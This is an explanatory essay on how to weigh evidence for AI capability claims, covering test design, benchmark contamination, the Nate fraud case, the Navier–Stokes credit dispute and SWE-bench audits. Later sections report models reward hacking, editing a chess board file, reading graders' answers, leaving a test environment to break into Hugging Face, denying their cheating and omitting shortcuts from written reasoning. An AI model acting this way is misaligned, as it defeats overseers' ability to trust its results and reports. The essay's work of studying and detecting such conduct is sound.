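However, most tests of AI systems use a fixed list of questions, and the answers take very little storage. The answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each fit into 250 bytes, and a program would need only a few kilobytes more to recognise each question in any order. Contamination can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

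A cheat who relays the questions to somebody else needs no stored answers. Block describes a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. He seems brilliant in both games but needs no skill at chess. The argument from size therefore does not rule out a hidden helper like the Turk's operator. To do that, the tester has to cut the machine off from outside help, which no choice of questions can do.

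The best way to test a machine that may have stored only some answers is to ask a question nobody could have prepared for. Shieber borrows an example from computer science. A graph here is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Someone claims to know that two huge, tangled graphs are different, and not the same graph drawn twice. The tester secretly tosses a coin to choose one, redraws it with the dots shuffled, and asks which it was. If the graphs differ, a person or machine that can tell them apart will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the redrawing gives no clue and every answer is a guess. The chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million for twenty rounds. After twenty correct answers, the tester is almost certain that the graphs differ, without having learned how the other party can tell.

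This convinces only the person who tossed the coin. Anyone else has to trust that the tosses were random and secret, which a transcript can't show. Shieber makes the same point about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects the system is known to handle well. A published conversation with an AI system is therefore weaker evidence for its readers than it was for the person who chose the questions.

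### How far a test should change your mind

A simple rule from probability theory gives the strength of a test. It uses odds, so that a claim four times as likely to be true as false has odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(pass | genuine) / P(pass | fake)

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after a pass. P(pass | genuine) is the probability that a system would pass if the claim were true, and P(pass | fake) is the probability that it would pass if the claim were false. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a pass supports the claim. If fakes pass a test as often as genuine systems do, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

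The following numbers for Vaucanson's duck are invented. Suppose a visitor starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the duck digests its food. Under ordinary feeding, a duck that digests might produce droppings 90 per cent of the time, and one preloaded with fake droppings 99 per cent of the time, because a pump is more reliable than a stomach. Seeing droppings therefore multiplies the visitor's odds by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, so a successful show should leave the visitor very slightly more suspicious.

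Now suppose that the visitor brings grain dyed in one of 20 colours, picked at random on the spot, and waits long enough for digestion. A genuine digester would produce the right colour 90 per cent of the time, while a preloaded store would match it by luck 5 per cent of the time. A match is therefore 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely if the duck really digests. Three matches in a row multiply the odds that it does by 18³ = 5,832, raising them from 1 to 1,000 to almost 6 to 1. Testing Vaucanson's flute-player with a visitor's own flute had the same merit.

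The figure of 5,832 assumes that the trials are independent and that every fake works from a preloaded store. If the exhibitor has bribed the person who picks the colours, the second and third passes add nothing to the first. The second assumption may also fail. The critic of 1755 suspected a coffee-grinder, and a duck that merely ground its grain and pushed it through would pass the dye test every time. If one fake in ten is a grinder, about 10 per cent of all fakes survive three trials, against 73 per cent of genuine digesters, and the ratio falls from 5,832 to about 7. Further trials with dyed grain never raise it above 8, because grinders pass those too. The visitor would do better to have a chemist examine the droppings, which is still a test from outside.

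The *Stanford Encyclopedia* treats Turing's test as evidence that grows stronger with longer sessions, more sessions and more expert judges. These improvements help only against fakes that the judges' questions could expose.

### The same rule for looking inside

Inspection also has misses and false alarms, so the same rule applies to it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a mechanic who opens a preloaded duck finds the second compartment 90 per cent of the time, and that in 1 per cent of genuine ducks he mistakes another cavity for a second compartment. Finding a second compartment then multiplies the odds of fraud by 90. Finding none multiplies the odds of a genuine duck by 0.99/0.10, or about 10, which is good evidence but far from proof. For spectators at Maelzel's show, the multiplier for finding nothing was close to 1, because they would see no operator whether or not the chest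 contained one.

Looking inside a neural network usually gives less clear evidence than opening up an automaton. Suppose a tool examines a model's activations and flags as "recalled from training" 60 per cent of the answers the model recalls and 40 per cent of those it works out. One flag multiplies the odds of recall by only 1.5. Ten independent flags would multiply them by about 58, but ten readings by one tool on one network probably share mistakes, so the true figure could be much closer to 1.5.

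The two rates are also harder to estimate for a network than for a clockwork machine. A watchmaker has opened enough machines to judge how often an honest one has a spare compartment. A researcher has to measure the rates on networks whose workings are already known, and those rates may not carry over to the network in question. An inspection with an unknown rate of false alarms may provide weaker evidence than an outside test like feeding the duck three handfuls of dyed grain.

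### Answers that prove themselves

For some claims, neither kind of caution is necessary. If a system gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them to check. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language, and a program can then check that every step follows from the rules. Someone still has to read the theorem to make sure it is the one they wanted, but they don't need to know how the system found the proof. A false proof has practically no chance of passing, so a single pass is enough to accept the proof, even if it came from a swindler or Block's table.

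The same proof is almost no evidence of whether the system discovered it unaided. A copied proof passes the checker just as an original one does, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is 1. The dispute over credit for OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes result can therefore continue even though the proof is correct.

Reliability on new inputs lies somewhere in between. Shieber calculates that if a system answers fewer than half of all questions of some kind correctly, its chance of getting more than three-quarters right is below 1 in 500 on 100 questions drawn at random, and below 1 in 10²⁷ on 1,000. The tester doesn't need to look inside the system to reach this conclusion, but does have to draw the questions from the same population that the system will face in use. A hospital can't sample next year's patients. If they differ from this year's, the hospital needs a reason to think the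 system's method will still work, and evidence about the process can supply one.

Testing is weakest for claims that a system *cannot* do something dangerous. One success proves that it can, while a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly or that it held back. Suppose that a harmless model is certain to fail every task, and a dangerous one has a 60 per cent chance of failing them all for one of those reasons. Failing every task then raises the odds that a model is harmless by a factor of only about 1.7.

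Results can depend heavily on how testers word the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested a version of the open model Qwen3 on 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. When a short addition to the prompt encouraged the model to protect its ability to act, 81.7 per cent of its usable responses proposed or endorsed such behaviour. With the same weights but an addition that forbade such behaviour, the figure was 2.8 per cent. The test measured what the model tended to propose, not what it could do, but a tester who had tried only the second wording would have badly underestimated how often the first could elicit such responses.

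### Systems that agree on every test

Some recent work goes further and argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can tell certain systems apart. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem to this effect. His subject is alignment, whether a system really follows the aims its makers intended, but the reasoning applies equally to capability claims. The theorem needs three assumptions:

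1. The tester sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. The system may respond to cues that distinguish testing from ordinary use.
3. There are two possible systems that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

It follows that those tests cannot show which of the two systems the tester has. The proof is sound, but the third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. By the rule above, the likelihood ratio for such a pair is exactly 1. The theorem does not determine the prior odds, which may heavily favour one system. Similarly, two bridges could behave the same under every load that engineers have tried and differently under the next one, but engineers have reasons beyond the tests to think this unlikely. The important question about AI is how often training produces a system that behaves well only when tested, and the theorem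 does not help answer it.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the danger with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. All the test layouts had visible guardrails. A safe agent failed in 0.009 per cent of the test runs, and an agent programmed to take risky shortcuts when guardrails were scarce failed in 0.008 per cent. In simulated use, where guardrails appeared only half the time, the safe agent failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the risky one in 48.381 per cent. This mainly shows that the test was too narrow, since ten runs under the conditions of use would have had about a 99.9 per cent chance of catching the risky agent.

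He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions included a notice of evaluation and another when they included a notice of ordinary use. It did so every time on new questions, so ordinary training can produce a model that switches in this way, at least when somebody sets out to make one. But the switch was fragile. When he reworded the notices, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and it gave no valid label in two-thirds of all cases. A tester who reworded the notice would have seen at once that something was odd.

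His most practical result is that a system's average behaviour can differ between testing and use only as far as the system can tell the two apart. The probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the cue carries about whether this is a test. If the cue gives the test away completely, I is about 0.69 and the limit is above 1, so it has no effect. If I is 0.005, the difference can't exceed ten percentage points. Testers can therefore overcome much of the limitation that the theorem seems to impose by making tests look like ordinary use.

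Even a perfectly disguised test can miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no failures. Inspection has an advantage in principle, because a model's weights determine how it responds to every input, including those nobody has tried. If two models respond differently to any input, their weights or the software around them must differ, and inspection could find that difference. Santos-Grueiro recommends adding internal evidence to behavioural tests for this reason. But he accepts that nobody yet knows how to establish that a particular internal feature will produce dependable behaviour, and several mechanisms may fit the same internal readings.

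## AI demonstrations checked against records

In the AI cases that most resemble the duck's hidden breadcrumb, the impressive result came, or may have come, from a call centre, a set of published papers, or another team's unpublished drafts rather than from the model's own work. Staff, company records and a search of the literature can expose such sources, and these cases did not depend on reading a neural network.

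### People behind the software

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in about 2018. A user who saw a pair of trainers on any shop's website could tap "buy" once, and the app would choose the size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that Nate's own AI did all this, except for a few unusual orders it couldn't handle. He raised more than $40 million.

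In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, which each carry up to twenty years in prison. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" while he was promoting it. Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines allegedly placed the orders by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a parallel civil case. The indictment contains only allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent.

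The technology news site The Information reported in 2022 that Nate used human labour, before prosecutors made their allegations (Fortune, 2025). Nate had an internal dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees to keep the rate secret, saying it was a trade secret. An investor would have learned more from one look at the dashboard than from a hundred test purchases, because the goods arrived whether software or a person placed the order.

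A determined customer might still have noticed delays, since people are much more likely than software to fall behind when thousands of orders arrive at once. Saniger seems to have worried about this. In the autumn of 2021, with the holiday rush approaching, he allegedly told his engineers to write simple bots to handle some purchases, although he had assured investors that Nate used none. But slow orders would have been weak evidence, because a shop's own website can also cause delays.

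Examining Nate's AI model would have been a poor check. Saniger had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, so an inspector would have found a real model, just as Maelzel's audiences saw real brass wheels, but would not have learned whether it completed any orders. Once the bots were running, even an accurate automation rate could have misled investors, because the bots could raise it while the AI completed no orders. An investigator would need a record of whether the AI, a bot or a person had placed each order.

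Using human operators is not fraud if the company discloses them. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household robot priced at $20,000. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* watched it fetch water and load a dishwasher while an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. 1X was open about this, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said early buyers would have to accept remote operators because the robot needed the data to learn. The demonstration was good evidence that Neo's hands could load a dishwasher, but it provided no evidence that its AI could. Someone who saw only a short clip could not have known whether a person or the AI was controlling the robot.

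### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed.

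Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, accepted that the model had found only published solutions, but said finding them was still difficult and useful. He had a point, since the person who knew the list best had overlooked those papers. The model's output included references, so the source of the solutions was not hidden. The false claim arose when people misread the word "open" on a website.

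The papers settled the matter because they had dates and anyone could read them. One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim to the first solution, but finding none doesn't prove that a solution is new, as Bloom's own list had just shown. The episode is a poor guide to what models can do now. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* mentions that an OpenAI model has since found a new solution to a problem Erdős posed in 1946.

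### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blow-up. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof-checking program Lean has confirmed every step, so the dispute is about where the ideas came from.

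The general approach is older than the dispute. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa build an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution of the equations, and together they make a solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). But adding up the layers left a rough outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

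Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on closing that gap in their own time. They used several AI tools, including OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, they reached a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force on 15 August.

OpenAI began later. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the company's effort to 1 September, when its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI ran a new internal model on all the open Millennium problems, as a large team of AI agents that could run code and message one another. The agents had a Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agent started. On 6 September, OpenAI researchers called Buckmaster to discuss announcing the results together. The talks went badly, and he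 published his results and his complaints late the next day.

### What each side says

Buckmaster was suspicious as soon as he heard that OpenAI's proof used a force, because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and Scientific American reports that they thought these prompts were private. Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and was told that the model did not look up user data. He says he then asked a further question about training and got no answer. He has called for an independent investigation but has not accused OpenAI of copying, and he wrote that he did not know whether the company had used his data.

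OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication. It gave separate groups of agents every official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, including the two that ask for a blow-up. About 100 agents first solved the Euler problem with no outside force, which is a different result from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Bubeck says in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that nobody on his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. His colleague Noam Brown says the model had no live access to the web.

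Buckmaster's first reason for suspicion is weaker than it sounds. The official versions that ask for a blow-up allow a smooth outside force, so agents working on them might well use one. The method is a better reason, because someone who knows that a force is allowed still has to work out how to build the solution. But the Madrid mathematicians had published their method, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine found that both teams relied heavily on the Madrid work. A general resemblance between the two proofs would therefore be poor evidence of copying. An unusual step that appears in both Buckmaster's drafts and OpenAI's proof, but in no published paper, would be much stronger evidence.

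OpenAI's statements about training are harder to assess because they changed within two days. On 8 September the company wrote that "de-identified data derived from their usage" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The following evening, Smithsonian Magazine reports, it ruled out any influence, through training or otherwise, from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months. That period began around 9 July, so it includes the breakthrough in August. But the pair had been working for almost a year, and the stronger denial doesn't cover their earlier drafts.

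The rumour alone may have been enough. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Willison (2026) compares the case to computer security, where word that a program has an undiscovered flaw can now prompt others to send AI agents to find it. Similarly, a company that hears of an unpublished proof has a reason to spend millions of dollars looking for its own. OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort. On this account, Buckmaster and Alpöge influenced when OpenAI tried the problem, even if nobody there saw any of their work.

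The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denies asking to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an employee of a rival company to be an author of that rewrite. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck offered the pair all the academic credit, and he confirms that a screenshot of the message is genuine. The message supports his claim that he began with good intentions, but he sent it before the disputed calls, so it can't show what he said on them.

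In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, they used a different method, in which a computer builds an approximate solution and the proof then shows that an exact one lies close by. The result is stronger than OpenAI's, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI found its proof in September.

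### "Very little human input"

Bubeck also claimed in the message that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. OpenAI's own published account describes a good deal of human direction. Staff chose the problems and the versions, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and used Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received such help.

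If Bubeck is right that his team lacked expertise, its members worked as managers and not as mathematicians. The agents would then deserve the credit for the mathematics, although "very little human input" would still be a misleading description of the project. The prompts would show which kind of work the team did. A specialist in fluid equations, even one who knows nothing about neural networks, could distinguish an instruction to share notes from a suggested sequence of layers.

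### Records that could settle it

Buckmaster's method, or something like it, could have reached OpenAI's proof by several routes, and each would leave different traces.

| Possible route | Records to examine |
|---|---|
| Staff heard about the method and passed it to the agents | All prompts, with times; staff messages from August and September |
| Agents came across the pair's drafts | The agents' logs; the contents of their stored copy of the internet |
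| The model learned from the drafts in training | The pair's Codex plan and privacy settings; a dated list of the training data |
| Agents took the method from published papers | Logs of which papers the agents opened, and when the idea first appeared in their messages |

TNW likewise says that the pair's Codex plans, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and the agents' logs would decide the matter. Buckmaster and Alpöge can themselves say which plans they had. Live Science notes that it is unclear whether Buckmaster had a business or personal account, which may determine whether OpenAI was allowed to train on his drafts. The training records would still matter, because permission alone wouldn't show whether OpenAI used the drafts. The dates of those records matter too, because OpenAI was still training the model in September and switched its agents to a newer version partway through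 the effort.

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. These would help with the first route in the table but could not rule out the others. The full logs would be more useful. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, too many for anyone to read, but an investigator could search them for the first mention of the layered construction and see what the agents had been reading just before. The investigator would need the complete set, because a selection made by OpenAI could leave out the important messages, much as Maelzel kept certain doors shut.

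Mathematicians have had little reason to keep such records, since a proof used to be enough. In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematician Peter Woit argues that those who use AI agents should now follow a version of the ethical standards of experimental science, and that publishing a proof alone will no longer be enough. Experimenters are used to keeping dated notebooks so that others can check how they got a result.

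Complete records could clear OpenAI by showing that the drafts were never in the training data, since the model then couldn't have learned from them. If the drafts were in the data, the records still wouldn't show whether they made any difference among trillions of other words. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the drafts, at enormous expense, or somebody would have to work out from the weights and activations what the model had learned from them.

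## Experiments on answers and written reasoning

Retraining a large model without the disputed text costs too much to do for every suspicious test score. A far cheaper check is to ask the model new questions whose answers it can't have seen, and compare its score with its score on the old ones. Anyone who can use the model can run this experiment without access to its weights or help from the developer.

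### How much a drop in score reveals

Contamination can help a model even if the model never memorized an answer word for word. It may have learned the steps of a published solution, or only that questions containing a certain phrase usually have the answer C.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fraction r of the old questions, and can work out a fraction s of all questions of this type, whether it has seen them or not. Then

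old score = r + (1 − r)s

new score = s

and so r = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score). If a model scores 90 per cent on the old questions and 80 per cent on new ones, r is 0.10/0.20, which is a half. A drop of ten points can therefore mean that the model had memorised half the test. The drop is small because the model would have solved most of the memorised questions anyway.

The formula assumes that the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, and that the model memorises hard and easy questions equally often. Chance alone would produce a ten-point gap about one time in twenty with 100 questions in each set, but almost never with 1,000.

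### Changing the questions

The most direct method is to write new questions that match the old ones in difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote about 1,200 school arithmetic problems to match a popular published set. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, but the best models scored almost as well as before. Their training data probably included the old problems too, but they could do the arithmetic without having been trained on the specific problems.

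Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam made a similar comparison for programming in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They gave models a written description of a bug and asked which file contained it, without showing them the code. The highest accuracy was 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, and 53 per cent on bugs from projects outside that family of tests. The gap suggests that the models relied on memory, but the two sets of bugs were not perfectly matched. SWE-bench Verified draws on some of the most popular Python projects, and a model could know their files from ordinary documentation without having seen the test.

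Testers can avoid some of this trouble by editing the old questions. For example, an old question might be how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 12 and 7 pencils break. A model that has memorised the answer, 29, will fail if the tester changes the 3 boxes to 5. But a model that has memorised "multiply, then subtract" will still pass, even though it may not understand when to subtract.

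*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, was designed to separate these cases. The researchers edited each of 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One edit left the original solution method intact, and the other changed the problem just enough that the method no longer worked. On the second kind, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. In some of the errors, the models applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. The total drop is harder to interpret, because problems that the standard method can't solve may simply be harder, and a human student would probably lose marks on them too.

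Another approach is to remove the right answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical examination questions with "None of the other answers". They used 68 questions for which a clinician had confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that reasons from the symptoms should be able to reject the remaining options. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by about 9 percentage points and Llama 3.3's by about 38. Llama's drop is good evidence that its original score overstated its medical reasoning. It doesn't prove memorisation, since a model may also have learned that "none of the others" is usually a decoy.

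In programming, testers can go further and set tasks that have no honest solution, for example by making the tests contradict the instructions. Any program that passes must then be cheating, perhaps by recognising the test's inputs and returning whatever the test expects. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 per cent without that instruction and 37.5 per cent with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's windows and menus, the same kind of instruction seems to have backfired with Opus 4.6, which cheated 24 per cent of the time without it and 31.6 per cent with it.

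Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used chess in a similar way. It told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly and hacked the game's software in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. Anyone who saw only the final positions would have taken o3 for one of the best chess players in the world. These experiments show that a model will cheat when it can't succeed honestly, but not how often it cheats when it could have succeeded honestly.

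The remaining method is to use questions written after training ended. In March 2025 Petrov and colleagues gave several leading models the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and expert judges marked the proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 per cent of the marks and every other model less than 5 per cent. Some of the same models had excellent scores on older competitions, but those mostly asked for a number, while the olympiad required full proofs. The new problems therefore tested a different skill, and the difference in scores is not necessarily due to contamination alone.

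The olympiad result also went out of date quickly. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Testing models on new questions has another weakness, which is that the questions are seldom entirely new. Someone writing an exam this year may unknowingly reproduce a problem from a ten-year-old forum post that was in the model's training data.

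None of these experiments alone can show why a model scored low. The new questions may be harder or unclear, the prompt may be poor, or the model may be sandbagging. A high score on good new questions is easier to interpret, because stored answers could not have produced it.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

For about eighteen months, AI companies announced new models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a real bug in one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in August 2024 from an older one. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the tasks, with three reviewing each one.

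OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised everyone to stop using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why the remaining tasks were so hard. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

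Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over some detail. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Other tests were too broad. A task about a mathematical function described one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the whole set, still well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 per cent. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 per cent. The leading models were therefore close to the highest score likely for an honest model, and a much higher score would have been suspicious.

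The faults also exposed contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. Unguessable names help detect contamination, because a model that gets one right must have seen it before. GPT-5.2 may have seen this one in the project's public release notes, which any experienced user of the software might have read. Such knowledge is ordinary, but it still made the score a poor measure of the ability to fix unfamiliar code. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the improvement over the previous six months, although the audit doesn't show that the improvement came from them.

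OpenAI then used GPT-5 to try to get other models to reveal the answers. GPT-5 was given the details of each task, including the human fix, and could question another model for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a snippet of the description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a fix from little more than the task's reference number. Because GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given them away, a separate model checked for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

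This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI didn't publish how many fixes each model could recite, so nobody can use the audit to correct their scores. Even if a model can recite a fix when prompted, it may have worked out the solution during the test without relying on memory. A model may also have learned something useful from a fix it can't recite.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Five months later, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30 per cent of the tasks in that set were broken too. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. The trail would include the results of checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. The second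 score would be especially useful because a reader could put both scores into the formula above.

### Agents that looked up the answers

An AI agent that can run commands can search for the answer during a test, even if it hasn't memorised it. In September 2025, people reading the logs of SWE-bench runs found that Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder had looked through the software's version history, which still contained later changes, including the human fixes.

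Before a run, Epoch AI now deletes everything dated after the bug report, and it blocks network access. These precautions stop a model from looking up a fix, though it could still remember one. Epoch AI still labels the benchmark "Flawed".

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described a more inventive case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had asked o3 to write a faster version of a program. When run, o3's code searched the grading software for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. METR found cheating in 39 of 128 runs on one set of tasks and in 8 of 1,087 on another. A likely reason is that models could read the scoring code in the first set and see how to exploit it.

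In July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Breaking into a company shows hacking skill, so a high score obtained this way would have been more misleading about how the agents got it than about what they could do.

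Testers can't rely on models to report their own cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Cheating rates vary widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent.

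Logs are good evidence about agents because every command passes through the tester's own computers, so the tester can keep all of them instead of relying on what the developer selects. But when an agent remembers a fix, its log looks just like a log of skilful work, because the agent opens the right file and makes the right change.

### Reasoning on display

Written reasoning only seems to fill this gap. It may run to several pages, often with false starts and corrections, and readers can easily mistake it for a view of the computation. Visitors who looked through the pierced copper of Vaucanson's duck made a similar mistake. They saw part of the mechanism, but that part played no role in producing the droppings.

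*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to check whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, or a note that somebody had obtained it through unauthorised access to a system. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

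| How often the reasoning mentioned a hint that the model had used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Hints from unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

In most cases, then, the model used the hint but left it out of its written justification. The experiment resembles Pfungst's test of Clever Hans, in which he changed the questioner's movements and watched the horse's answer change. The omission doesn't require dishonesty. Von Osten's account of how his horse did arithmetic was sincere but wrong.

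The same team trained models in six artificial settings where a shortcut earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of cases.

A model can copy a hinted answer without any working, so it had little need to write the hint down. These rates therefore don't mean that three-quarters of all written reasoning is false. Shah and Farquhar (2026), who work on safety at Google DeepMind, argue in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that reasoning is often misleading on easy tasks but has to be informative on hard ones. A network does only a fixed amount of computation before it produces the next word. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division.

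Anthropic's experiment is a less severe test of Shah and Farquhar's argument than it appears. Both models mentioned the hints less often on a harder set of questions, by 44 per cent for Claude and 32 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 in relative terms, which seems to contradict the argument. But a hint makes a hard question as easy as any other, since the model can copy the answer in both cases. Shah and Farquhar also acknowledge that their argument shows only that the information must be on the page, not that a human reader will understand it.

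### Google's accidental penalty

The way developers train a model can make its written reasoning less informative. A model learns to reason partly by trial and error, with an automatic grader rewarding good results. If the grader also penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

Google accidentally let this happen in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026) reproduces the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words in the reasoning, fell by 61 per cent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them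 rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

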